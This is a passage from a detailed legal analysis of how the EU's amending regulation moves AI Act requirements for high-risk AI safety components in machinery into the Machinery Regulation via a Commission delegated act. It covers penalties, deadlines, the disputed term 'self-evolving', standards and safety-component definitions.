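| Article 49 | Register the system in an EU database | Not named, unmatched; would not have applied to machinery anyway |
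| Article 86 | Explain individual decisions to the people affected | Not named, unmatched; would not have applied to machinery anyway |

The mandate lists every core requirement and the organisational duties that keep a system safe after sale. Most of the duties it omits are standard in EU product law, and machine makers must meet them whatever the Commission writes. Articles 27, 49 and 86 apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III to the AI Act, so omitting them does not reduce protection for people who work beside machines.

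The loss of Article 25 is more serious than its place in the table may suggest. Suppose a robot manufacturer buys the AI model for its stop function from a software company. Under Article 25(4), the two companies would have had to agree in writing on what information, technical access and assistance the supplier must provide so that the manufacturer could comply. Similarly, when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to disclose, where relevant, the system's known limitations and failure modes.

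A robot manufacturer will now have to obtain this information by contract, which may be difficult for a small firm that buys from a large supplier. The Machinery Regulation solves part of the problem because it treats a company that sells safety software separately as a manufacturer with its own duties, but it does not cover a company that supplies only a model or training data. The amending regulation removes the duties in Article 25(2) and (4) for machinery, while making breaches of them punishable by fines where they still apply.

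A delegated act cannot restore Article 26 either. Annex III to the Machinery Regulation addresses the people who design and build machines, so duties on employers do not belong in it. Any protection from such duties has to come from workplace law.

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to companies that use AI. Read literally, Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in machines from Article 4 but not other AI in the same machines. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this, though the same was already true of Section B products such as tractors. In any case, the amended Article 4 is a mild duty, since employers must support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

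Small manufacturers could also lose some relief under the move. Article 63 of the AI Act now lets small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. The mandate does not mention Article 63, so small machine makers will have this relief only if the Commission copies it.

### Penalties

Article 2(2) also excludes Article 99 of the AI Act, which sets fines for breaches of the high-risk duties. The maximum fine for a provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and the amending regulation extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. A robot manufacturer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore have been fined up to €60 million, and one with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000.

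The Machinery Regulation contains no such amounts. Each Member State sets its own penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive and may include criminal penalties for serious infringements. According to IBF Solutions, Member States had to report their penalty rules to the Commission by 20 October 2026. That was long before anyone could know which AI requirements the penalties would enforce.

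Machine makers will not necessarily pay less. The AI Act's figures are upper limits, so a national authority could always have imposed a small fine. Authorities can also order an unsafe machine off the market under either law, which may cost a manufacturer more than the fine. But machinery loses a common scale for fines, so the same failure to test a robot's stop function could bring a heavy fine in one country and a light one in another. The Commission cannot correct this because its power extends only to Annex III.

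### Whether "reflected" and "consistent" mean equal

industriAll Europe anticipated the problem of wording in May 2026. It asked the institutions whether the final text would contain a binding non-regression clause, a guarantee that the transfer would not reduce workers' protection. Article 3 contains no such clause, and the nearest thing to one is the requirement of "consistent" protection.

The same regulation uses different wording for other products. For aviation, the AI Act's requirements "shall be taken into account", which is weaker than ensuring that they are reflected. For products still in Section A, the Commission may set aside a requirement only where sector law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection". Parliament's version of March 2026 would have made the AI Act's core requirements part of machinery law unchanged. Lawmakers therefore had stronger wording available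 for machinery but did not use it.

The UK government similarly suggests in its memorandum that the word "reflected" may allow the Commission to consider the particular features of the machinery sector, which would permit "further streamlining and sector-specific adaptation". EUROGIP also expects the effect to depend on what the delegated acts contain and how far they adapt the requirements to machines, although it reads the lawmakers' stated aim as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them.

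The Commission can adapt the AI Act's requirements to machinery without weakening them. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy. For a robot, the Commission could tie that level to the arm's speed and stopping distance, which would give workers a more precise safeguard than the Act does. It could also decide that good test results make detailed rules on training data unnecessary. Manufacturers might call this consistent protection, but an investigator would find it harder to trace a failure to the data.

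"Consistent" probably refers to the overall level of protection. Recital 42 supports this reading, since it calls for protection consistent with the AI Act and explains the deadline as a way to avoid a "legal gap". A clearly lower level would be hard to defend. The Commission could still reword a requirement, merge it with another or leave it out as not "relevant" to machinery. The ETUC wants every safeguard to carry over, but the text does not guarantee that.

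The mandate is also narrower than the AI Act because the Commission may add only health and safety requirements. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well, and its data rules cover bias that leads to discrimination. If a robot's camera detects workers with dark skin less reliably, that is a safety defect the Commission can plainly regulate. Bias that causes no physical harm fits the mandate less well.

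Incident reporting raises the same issue. The Osborne Clarke text defines a serious incident as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. The Commission may carry over only the parts that concern health and safety. Ståhl and Romani's near miss would not have been a serious incident even under the AI Act, because the system's failure harmed nobody.

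### Organisational duties in a product annex

Annex III to the Machinery Regulation sets requirements for the design and construction of machines, which a machine has to meet when it goes on sale. Most of Articles 9 to 15 can be written as requirements of this kind, since a notified body can examine whether a robot records events or lets a person stop it. The other four articles in the mandate are about how a company behaves. Article 73, for example, may require a manufacturer to report an accident five years after selling the robot, and no inspection before sale can establish that the manufacturer will do so.

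Annex III already contains one duty of this kind, the manufacturer's risk assessment. Article 72 of the AI Act shows how others could be included. It requires monitoring after sale to follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission could require machine makers to have such a plan before sale, along with procedures for storing logs and reporting incidents, so that an authority could check the documents in advance. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the AI Act plans by 2 September 2027, and it could adapt these for machinery.

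Enforcing the plan would still be awkward once the machine is in use. Continuing duties on manufacturers belong in the Machinery Regulation's articles, which the Commission cannot amend under this mandate. A manufacturer accused of failing to report an accident could argue that Annex III governs the machine and that the machine complied on the day of sale. A good reply would be that Parliament and the Council expressly named Article 73 and must have wanted it to have some effect, but a clear obligation in the articles would have avoided the dispute.

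Annex III could require a quality management system that nobody outside the company checks before the machine goes on sale. For Section A products, Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes an assessment of the provider's quality management system part of the conformity assessment. Under machinery law, however, a manufacturer may choose an EU type-examination, which does not cover quality management, and the Commission's mandate does not let it change these procedures.

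### Whether workers are in limbo

The Social Europe commentary states that the AI Act's obligations "no longer apply" to AI safety components in machinery, but those obligations had not yet begun to apply to any product. A fair way to test whether machinery is in "limbo" is therefore to compare it with a product that stayed in Section A, such as lifts.

| Scenario | Start for lifts | Start for machinery | Extra gap for machinery |
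|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | None |
| Postponement without the move | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | None |
| Move, with a punctual delegated act | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | None |
| Move, with an act six months late | 2 August 2028 | 2 February 2029 | Six months |
| Move, with no act | 2 August 2028 | No date | Indefinite |

Because of the postponement, workers lose a year of protection compared with the original Act, as do people who depend on AI in lifts. Moving machinery to Section B adds no further delay if the Commission acts on time.

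If the Commission is late, nothing in the amending regulation would bring Articles 9 to 15 back into force for machines on 3 August 2028. Using AI Act standards in the interim would not replace those articles, because standards create no legal requirements. Machines would still be subject to the Machinery Regulation's existing rules, some of which concern AI, but not to the additional duties.

Parliament, the Council or a Member State could take the Commission to court for failing to act, but this remedy is slow. The Commission had until December 2013 to adopt delegated acts setting criteria for hormone-disrupting substances in biocides. It missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had acted unlawfully. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017, almost four years late.

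A delay would affect few products at first. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk test at present, although it expects the number to grow. The ETUC's complaint is therefore stronger on the content of the rules than on the delay. A lift manufacturer can already read Articles 9 to 15 and begin designing for 2028, whereas a robot manufacturer knows which articles the Commission must reflect but not how it will word the requirements.

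#### The latest date for the Commission to act

Parliament or the Council can extend the two-month objection period to four months. To allow for this and still meet the deadline of 2 August 2028, the Commission must notify them of the act by 1 April 2028. Because 1 April is a Saturday, the last working day for notification is Friday 31 March.

The Commission could notify the act as late as 1 June if neither Parliament nor the Council asked for more time. If either did, the objection period would run until 1 October and the act would miss the deadline by two months. Parliament and the Council can also shorten it by both confirming early that they will not object.

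Delegated acts under the AI Act itself have a longer period of three months, extendable by three. The machinery procedure thus gives the Commission two more months to draft and the two institutions less time for the checking that Ståhl and Romani ask of them.

Notification on 31 March 2028 would also leave no time for a second attempt. To have a replacement ready by the deadline, the Commission would need to notify the first version by the end of August 2027, assuming that Parliament or the Council blocked it after four months and that the Commission took three months to revise it. Agreement on a revised text could take longer than three months.

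Even an act that passed at the last moment would be a problem for manufacturers. If the scrutiny period ended on 31 July 2028, they would have two days between learning that the requirements were final and having to meet them. The Machinery Regulation gave them about three and a half years between publication and application. The short notice is the best argument for the ETUC's demand that the Commission finish well before the deadline, and industry has as much reason to demand it.

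### Machine types already on sale

Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts systems placed on the market before the high-risk duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amending regulation explains that placing one unit on the market before then is enough to exempt later identical units. A manufacturer that sells the first lift of a new model in July 2028 can therefore keep selling identical lifts after 2 August without meeting Articles 9 to 15, and the exemption has no general end date.

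Article 111 still applies to machinery, but it limits only the application of the AI Act and does not mention requirements in Annex III to the Machinery Regulation. Article 3 contains no transition rule for those requirements. EU product law normally applies to each unit rather than to the model, so without a special rule, every robot that a manufacturer places on the market from 2 August 2028 would have to meet the new requirements, including robots of a type it had sold for years. People who work beside those robots would have better protection than people who use an older model of lift.

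The Commission's treatment of existing certificates supports the same conclusion. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of a meeting on 27 April 2026, records that certificates issued by notified bodies under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire, but that the machines must also meet any new AI or cybersecurity requirements that apply to them. If a machine needs a new type-examination for those requirements, the manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only the new points. The minutes show that the Commission can bring existing types under new rules without making manufacturers repeat the whole assessment. However, they concern the rules that start in January 2027, and the Commission may treat the later AI requirements differently.

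Manufacturers are likely to ask for the same exemption as Section A companies. They can argue that protection "consistent" with the AI Act should include its grace period. The ETUC could reply that the delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, and that an open-ended exemption would leave many new machines outside them. The text is unclear on this point. The question does not affect machines already in use in factories, because a new design requirement applies to them only if someone substantially modifies them.

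### The state of the drafting in December 2026

In their Social Europe commentary, Ståhl and Romani write that the Commission "has launched a proposal" to amend the Machinery Regulation. It is unclear which proposal they mean. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would not have changed the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission adopts delegated acts itself, without a legislative proposal. In the week before the commentary appeared, the UK government and EUROGIP described the delegated acts as still to come. Ståhl and Romani may mean the mandate in Article 3.

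The Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026, although it could have opened a consultation that attracted little attention. It normally publishes draft delegated acts for four weeks of comment, so a draft should be public well before adoption. The timetable with milestones that the ETUC asked for does not seem to exist yet.

Before the machinery act, the Commission must also publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law by 1 August 2027 and complete its acts on equivalent protection in Section A by 2 August 2027. Like the machinery act, both tasks require it to compare AI requirements with existing product rules. Drafting them all together would make sense, but a delay in one could then hold up the others.

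The expert group on machinery is an obvious body to prepare the act. At the group's April meeting, the day before talks between Parliament and the Council failed, the Commission gave only an oral update on the omnibus proposals and referred people with concerns to those two institutions. The group provisionally scheduled its next meeting for 22 October 2026. It is also helping to produce a guide to the Machinery Regulation, with AI as one of the main subjects, but the Commission confirmed that the guide will not be binding.

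Trade unions already have some access to this group. At the April meeting, the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), the ETUC's research body, presented a paper on unclear seat belt rules for mobile machinery and asked whether the guide could clarify them. The Commission explained that it had intended to make seat belts mandatory, but the final regulation also allows alternatives such as a padded interior. Member States replied that the guide could offer an interpretation, but that courts would follow the legal text. Guidance on a gap in the delegated act on AI would have the same limit.

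## The Machinery Regulation's own rules for AI, and the standards used to meet them

The Machinery Regulation already contains rules on AI, which manufacturers must follow from 20 January 2027 whatever the Commission writes in its delegated act. Ståhl and Romani's claim that the regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties is therefore too broad. It has no equivalent for training data and bias, as they say, but it does have one for cybersecurity, which they also list. Whether it has equivalents of several other duties depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", a term the regulation uses repeatedly but never defines.

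### The rules that apply from January 2027

Most of these rules are in Annex III. Some apply to every machine with a control system, while others apply only to machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

#### Control systems

Requirement 1.2.1 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation covers control systems. In any machine, a hardware fault or an error in the control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

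Read literally, the Machinery Regulation's rule on errors is stricter than Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy. If an industrial robot's AI stop function failed to detect someone, an authority could argue that an error in the control logic had created a hazard, which the regulation forbids. The manufacturer could reply that no camera system detects everyone. Annex III makes some allowance for this, because a machine need only come as close as possible to an objective that the state of the art cannot meet. It does not define how close an AI system must come, and only technical standards set numerical reliability levels for safety controls.

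Requirement 1.2.1 sets three further rules for machines with self-evolving behaviour. They must not act outside their defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. Their software-based safety systems must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and this data must remain available for one year.

That retention period is longer than the six-month minimum for keeping logs under Article 19 of the AI Act. But the machinery record is kept only to demonstrate conformity to a national authority that gives reasons for its request.

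#### Protection against corruption

Requirement 1.1.9 concerns accidental or deliberate interference with a machine's software, data and connections. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data on which the machine's compliance depends. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, and it must collect evidence of any intervention in that software.

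Requirement 1.2.1 adds a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must cover five years from each upload. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks that could create a hazard.

These rules apply whether or not the machine is self-evolving. In the robot, the trained model's parameters would almost certainly count as critical software or data, so an investigator could find out from the log which version was running on the day of an accident, but not why that version failed to stop the arm. The Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity duties are binding, but Article 15 of the AI Act is more specific about attacks peculiar to AI, such as manipulated training data or images altered to deceive the model.

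#### Risk assessment and documentation

If a machine is meant to evolve, its risk assessment must include the hazards the manufacturer can foresee from that evolution over the machine's lifetime. Recital 32 adds software updates that the manufacturer plans at the time of sale.

The technical documentation must contain the source code or programming logic of safety-related software, which an authority can request if it needs it to check compliance. If sensor data control safety-related operations, the manufacturer must also describe, "where appropriate", the system's capabilities and limitations and its data, development, testing and validation processes. This duty covers such machines in general, so it applies to the robot even if its AI never changes after the sale.

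The Machinery Regulation also requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to respond appropriately to people and to tell operators in a comprehensible way "what it is going to do and why".

#### Autonomous mobile machinery

The Machinery Regulation has special rules for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse trucks, which can travel and work without an operator's permanent involvement. These machines must work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles. They need both if the risk assessment shows that one measure is not enough.

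Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function. This gives a human supervisor a complete and accurate remote view of the machine's movements and alerts them to dangerous situations that require intervention. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is switched off. The function provides human oversight, but it does not help the driver of an ordinary truck with an AI brake, because that truck is not autonomous.

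#### Mandatory checks by a notified body

Annex I, Part A, contains two entries on AI. Item 5 covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Item 6 covers machines with a built-in system of this kind that has not been sold separately. Under item 6, a notified body has to examine only the AI system, not the rest of the machine.

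The manufacturer can choose between an EU type-examination, an assessment of its full quality assurance system, and verification of each individual machine, all of which involve a notified body. The April 2026 draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm that a notified body must be involved for Part A, but that for Part B a manufacturer can declare compliance itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A robot maker that buys a certified safety component does not need a second certificate just for building it in.

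The Commission can move a category between Part A and Part B by delegated act. A lack of harmonised standards is only one reason for keeping a high-risk category in Part A, so better standards would weaken the case for mandatory checks on AI but might not end it. According to the Machinery Expert Group (2025) minutes, the Commission reviews the lists using accident data, which Member States had to supply by 20 July 2025 and must supply every five years after that. Data from before mid-2025 can hardly contain much about AI safety functions, so the first review is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

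### What is missing beside the AI Act

The table compares the AI Act's main requirements with the rules that will apply to machines before the Commission's delegated act.

| Subject in the AI Act | Existing rule for machinery | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risk assessment before sale, including foreseeable evolution | Regular revision using data from machines in use |
| Training data (Article 10) | Description of the data, where appropriate | Quality criteria and checks for bias |
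| Documentation (Article 11) | Technical documentation, with source code on request | Small |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Software log for five years; decision record for one year if self-evolving | Decision records for other AI |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Instructions for use; communication of planned actions if self-evolving | Specific information on how to interpret the AI's output |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Stop controls; supervision of autonomous mobile machines; correction if self-evolving | Design that helps people avoid relying too much on the AI |
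| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Faults and logic errors must not create hazards | Declared accuracy levels |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Protection against corruption and malicious attack | Measures against attacks peculiar to AI |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Required only if the manufacturer chooses full quality assurance | A duty for every provider |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Correction of unsafe products and notice to authorities | A monitoring plan and a duty to report serious incidents |

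The largest gap is in data governance. Suppose the robot's manufacturer trained its AI mostly on pictures of people standing upright in good light, and the system often misses a technician kneeling beside the arm. Article 10 of the AI Act would require training data that are sufficiently representative of the people and the setting in which the robot works. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer, at most, to describe its data and does not define when data are inadequate.

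Rules on training data are useful mainly for situations that nobody thinks of testing, because gaps in the data can show where a system is likely to fail. For situations that someone does think of testing, a manufacturer could reasonably argue that only the result matters. On this argument, if the robot reliably stops for kneeling people, the composition of the training data is irrelevant, and if it doesn't, the robot already violates Annex III.

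The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024) partly addresses bias by calling for machinery standards that aim at equal performance for people of different gender, age and height. This could help the technician if the organisations that write the standards test people in different postures. But the request instructs those organisations and places no duty on manufacturers, and the Commission had not yet adopted this draft.

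### The dispute over "self-evolving"

An AI system that detects people is usually trained before it is sold. The manufacturer then freezes the model, so its parameters stay the same and it does not learn from what the cameras see in the factory. Some other systems continue to learn in use. Items 5 and 6 clearly cover safety systems that continue to learn, but it is unclear whether they also cover frozen ones.

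Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads "self-evolving" broadly, counting even pre-trained, frozen models, though it acknowledges that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, since more machines would need outside testing, but the regulation's wording offers real support for it.

Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model does not clearly fit this exclusion, because it cannot learn in use but its behaviour was not programmed line by line. Recital 54 justifies the outside checks by citing data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen model depends on data and is opaque in much the same way as one that continues to learn. The narrow reading, under which items 5 and 6 cover only systems that keep learning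 in use, could also leave those items with almost nothing to cover. Requirement 1.2.1 already forbids dangerous changes during learning, and few manufacturers would let an emergency stop change its own behaviour in use.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading, because a model that never changes is not evolving. Items 5 and 6 also mention machine learning separately, so "self-evolving" would be redundant if it covered every product of machine learning. The rule on risk assessment refers to an "intended evolution" during the machine's lifetime, which makes little sense for a model that does not change.

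The legislative history does not settle the matter. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed safety software "including AI systems", and lawmakers replaced this with the present wording. They clearly wanted a smaller category, but may only have meant to remove conventional software.

A common practice falls between the two cases. A manufacturer might collect images from its robots, retrain the model at headquarters every few months and send out an update. The robot's behaviour evolves over the years, but the manufacturer makes each change. On the narrow reading, this is probably an ordinary software update, although a worker beside the robot would face many of the same risks as beside one that learns on site.

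#### What the Commission has said

The Commission's 2024 draft request for standards treats high-risk AI in machinery as equivalent to self-evolving systems that ensure safety functions. This gives the broad reading some support, since under the narrow one the AI Act's requirements would rarely apply to machinery. However, the draft repeats the disputed term without explaining it and contains only Commission staff's preliminary views.

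Manufacturers have been waiting for the Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation. According to IBF Solutions, the expert group approved several draft chapters on 5 November 2026, and the Commission released them as a "Temporary and Partial Publication". These chapters may still change. They explain requirements in Annex III, but items 5 and 6 are in Annex I, so a clear answer on mandatory checks may have to wait for the complete guide, which the Commission expected to publish in the last quarter of 2026. The guide is not binding, so only the EU Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the term.

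The Commission also published draft guidelines on high-risk AI on 19 May 2026. They concern Article 6 of the AI Act and create no new obligations (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026). They may influence how people understand the Machinery Regulation, but they cannot define its terms.

#### What each reading means in practice

| Safety system | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model that learns in use, built into a robot | Notified body checks the AI system | Notified body checks the AI system |
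| Frozen model in a person detector sold separately | Notified body always required | Self-assessment possible if suitable harmonised standards exist |
| Frozen model that the robot maker builds in itself | Notified body checks the AI system | No outside check unless the robot is in a listed category for another reason |
| Conventional safety software built into a robot | Not covered by items 5 and 6 | Not covered by items 5 and 6 |

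The readings differ less for detectors that are sold separately. Part B lists protective devices that detect the presence of people, so without standards that cover all the relevant requirements, their manufacturers need a notified body anyway. The readings differ most when a robot maker develops the AI itself. On the narrow reading, that company could assess its own frozen model and sell the robot without any independent examination.

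The narrow reading would also remove the duty to record the safety decisions of a frozen model, because requirement 1.2.1 uses the same term. The missing record in Ståhl and Romani's warehouse story would then be lawful. The dispute also affects which machines the delegated act will cover, because the AI Act's test for high-risk status depends partly on whether the product needs a third-party check.

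Neither reading is clearly right. The wording favours the narrow one, but the reasons in Recital 54 apply almost fully to frozen models, and the Court of Justice often gives considerable weight to a law's purpose. A cautious manufacturer will involve a notified body, because spending money and time on an unnecessary certificate is better than risking the machine's removal from the market for lack of a required one.

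### The request to postpone the AI checks

Industry cited this uncertainty to argue for delay. In September 2025, a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) asked the Commission to postpone the procedures for items 5 and 6 until at least 24 months after the guide had clarified them. If the guide clarifies them at the end of 2026, this would have delayed the procedures until at least the end of 2028, after the deadline for the Commission's new AI requirements.

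IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* lists four European associations as signatories: CECE for construction equipment, CECIMO for machine tools, EGMF for garden equipment and FEM for materials handling, which includes forklift trucks. The associations also wanted requirement 1.1.9 and the five-year software log to start on 11 December 2027, together with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the cybersecurity of digital products. They did not ask to delay the one-year record of safety decisions.

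The associations' best argument was that safety functions are built deep into a machine's architecture, so a company that learns late that its AI needs an outside check may have to choose different hardware and software. They also did not expect the cybersecurity standards until late 2026, and complained that nobody had explained what authorities would want to see in the software log.

The ETUC opposed the request in November 2025. It argued that a delay tied to the guide could last indefinitely, since the guide was already late. It also pointed out that notified bodies can work without harmonised standards. Accreditation bodies can review a notified body's procedures against the state of the art, check its staff's competence and have them demonstrate their methods on test models. This was a good answer to anyone who thought the checks were impossible without standards. Its claim that Annex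 I is clear was less convincing, because the ETUC did not say whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving.

The associations published a second version in early 2026 that dropped the request on AI and kept the one on cybersecurity. They gave no reason, though IBF Solutions suggests that a narrower request may have seemed more likely to succeed. In the new version, they put compliance costs at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, plus another €5 million for certain manufacturers. These figures cover the cybersecurity requirements, not the AI checks. The amending regulation did not change the January 2027 start date for either set of rules.

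#### Whether the ETUC changed its position

In its 2025 reply, the ETUC praised the Machinery Regulation because it "expressly addresses" new technological risks, including cybersecurity and AI. Nine months later, two of its officials wrote that the regulation had no equivalent of the AI Act's duties in areas including cybersecurity.

The two positions are mostly compatible. In 2025 the ETUC expected machines to be subject to both laws and was defending the outside checks in one of them. It could consistently believe that the Machinery Regulation deals with AI but cannot replace the AI Act. The gaps in data governance and quality management support this view.

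The ETUC described the regulation's cybersecurity requirements as mandatory in 2025 and fought to keep their starting date, so its officials should not have presented cybersecurity as unregulated in 2026. The dispute over "self-evolving" would have given them a stronger argument. In its 2025 reply, the ETUC assumed that any machine with AI in a safety function would go to a notified body. If the narrow reading of that term prevails, many will not, and workers will have less protection than the ETUC believed when it called the text clear.

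### Standards from the AI Act as a bridge

The amending regulation adds Article 20(10) to the Machinery Regulation to help manufacturers during the transition. If the high-risk AI in a machine complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards, the AI is presumed to meet the requirements of Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". The same applies to common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission writes itself when standards are unavailable. The presumption lasts until standards or common specifications on high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation.

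Annex III does not yet contain any requirements expressly for high-risk AI systems. The Commission has to add them by delegated act. Until it does, the presumption of conformity that a manufacturer gains by following an AI Act standard has no requirements to apply to.

One solution is to treat Article 20(10) as having no effect until the delegated act applies. It would then have the sensible purpose of letting machine makers use the AI Act's standards to meet the new AI requirements from August 2028, when there would probably be no machinery standards for those requirements.

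Alternatively, the article could already cover Annex III's existing rules on self-evolving systems. This would make it useful from January 2027, but the standards were not written for those rules. For example, six months of logs might satisfy a standard based on the AI Act, but under requirement 1.2.1 the record must be kept for one year. A manufacturer should not be able to rely on the standard to halve that period. Recital 42 of the amending regulation refers to standards that "cover the relevant essential requirements", which suggests that a presumption of conformity cannot extend to a rule the standard does not cover.

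The dormant reading is more plausible, so Ståhl and Romani were somewhat too optimistic in welcoming the bridge as a source of continuity. The bridge gives manufacturers a good idea of what the Commission may later accept, but probably no legal advantage before the delegated act applies.

Article 20(10) also does not remove the need for a notified body. Products in Part A need one whichever standards the manufacturer follows. For products in Part B, the manufacturer can self-assess only by following standards specific to that category of machine, but the AI Act's standards cover AI in general.

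The article could even weaken the Commission's future requirements. For example, the delegated act might require manufacturers to tie the accuracy of a robot's AI to the arm's stopping distance, which a general AI standard would not do. A manufacturer that followed the standard might still claim the presumption of conformity. The Commission could prevent this by stating in the delegated act which of its requirements the AI Act's standards do not cover.

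### Which standards exist in December 2026

The Commission's request for AI Act standards covers ten subjects. Apart from the published standard on quality management, CEN and CENELEC were still working on nine of them in October 2026:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of data
- logging
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment

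The finished standard is of little use to machine makers for now. It corresponds to the quality management requirements in Article 17 of the AI Act, and Annex III to the Machinery Regulation does not yet include such requirements. Publication by CEN and CENELEC also gives no presumption of conformity unless the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

Under Recital 21 of the amending regulation, the Commission should request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product laws. These would suit a robot maker better than general AI standards. But they are to build on AI Act standards already cited in the Official Journal, so they will take even longer.

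The Machinery Regulation's standards are also late. A large share of the old directive's standards need revision to match the new requirements. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report on the April 2026 meeting, describes a gap analysis covering AI-based safety functions, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. If an old standard has a gap, the Commission plans to cite it with a restriction instead of rejecting it. The Commission expected to publish the first citations in the third quarter of 2026.

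A restricted citation would let the robot maker use a familiar standard for guards and emergency stops, but the maker would still have to prove by other means that the AI is safe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

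If standards remain unavailable, the Commission can adopt common specifications for machinery. It can do this only if it has requested a standard and the request was refused, or the standard was late or unsuitable, and if it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. Recital 47 of the Machinery Regulation limits this period to one year after the deadline for the standard. The Commission must repeal a common specification once it cites a standard on the same requirements. Common specifications could shorten the wait, but the Commission would need the technical expertise that it normally gets from the standards organisations.

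### Whether standards are law

Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot replace law. The EU Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in two judgments, which complicates this claim.

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a contractor had bought crushed stone for the foundations of a building in Dublin, and pyrite in the stone made it swell and damage the floors. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that it could do so. Although a private body wrote the standard, it implemented an EU directive, the Commission had supervised its preparation, and its citation in the Official Journal gave it legal effects. It had those effects even though manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways.

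In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, mainly to protect copyright. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to find out what the law requires of products. In its draft request for machinery standards, the Commission takes account of this judgment and warns CEN and CENELEC that they may have to accept public access to the standards they write.

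These rulings help workers in two practical ways. A union could request the standard for a robot's detection system and see which postures, lighting conditions and distances it requires the manufacturer to test. If the parties to a case disagreed about what the standard meant, the national court could ask the Court of Justice to interpret it.

Neither judgment lets a standard create a duty that the legislation omits. In both cases, the standard had legal effects because an EU law set requirements and linked compliance with the standard to them. If the delegated act contained nothing on training data, a robot maker could ignore a standard on data quality without breaking the Machinery Regulation. The ETUC is therefore right that workers need the requirement itself to be in law.

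Still, once a requirement exists, standards have more power than the slogan suggests. Many companies will follow the standard because proving that another solution is safe is expensive. If the delegated act merely calls for "appropriate" accuracy, the people who write the standard will largely decide how often a robot may fail to detect a worker. In its draft request, the Commission tells CEN and CENELEC to make it possible for trade unions to take part in that work, and the ETUC's members have as much reason to do so as to take part in the negotiations on the delegated act.

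## Which AI systems count as safety components

The European Union's amending regulation limits the Commission's delegated act to AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. That article therefore still matters for machinery, even though most of the Act no longer applies there directly. Other AI systems in machines will remain subject to the Machinery Regulation's existing rules but not to the new requirements.

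Article 6(1) sets two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws in Annex I to the AI Act, or be such a product itself. That law must also require third-party conformity assessment for the product. For machinery, the second condition probably excludes more systems than the definition of a safety component, which the trade unions have focused on.

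### The old and new definitions

Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it meets either a purpose test or a failure test.

| Test | Original AI Act | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The component "fulfils a safety function" for a product or AI system | Same words, plus an explanation: it does so where "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property |
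| Failure | The component's "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people's health and safety or property | Unchanged |

The amendment keeps the original wording and explains a term that the Act had left undefined. Under recital 7, the provider determines the intended purpose. The recital excludes AI intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. Under the same recital, AI does not acquire a safety function merely by being part of a regulated product.

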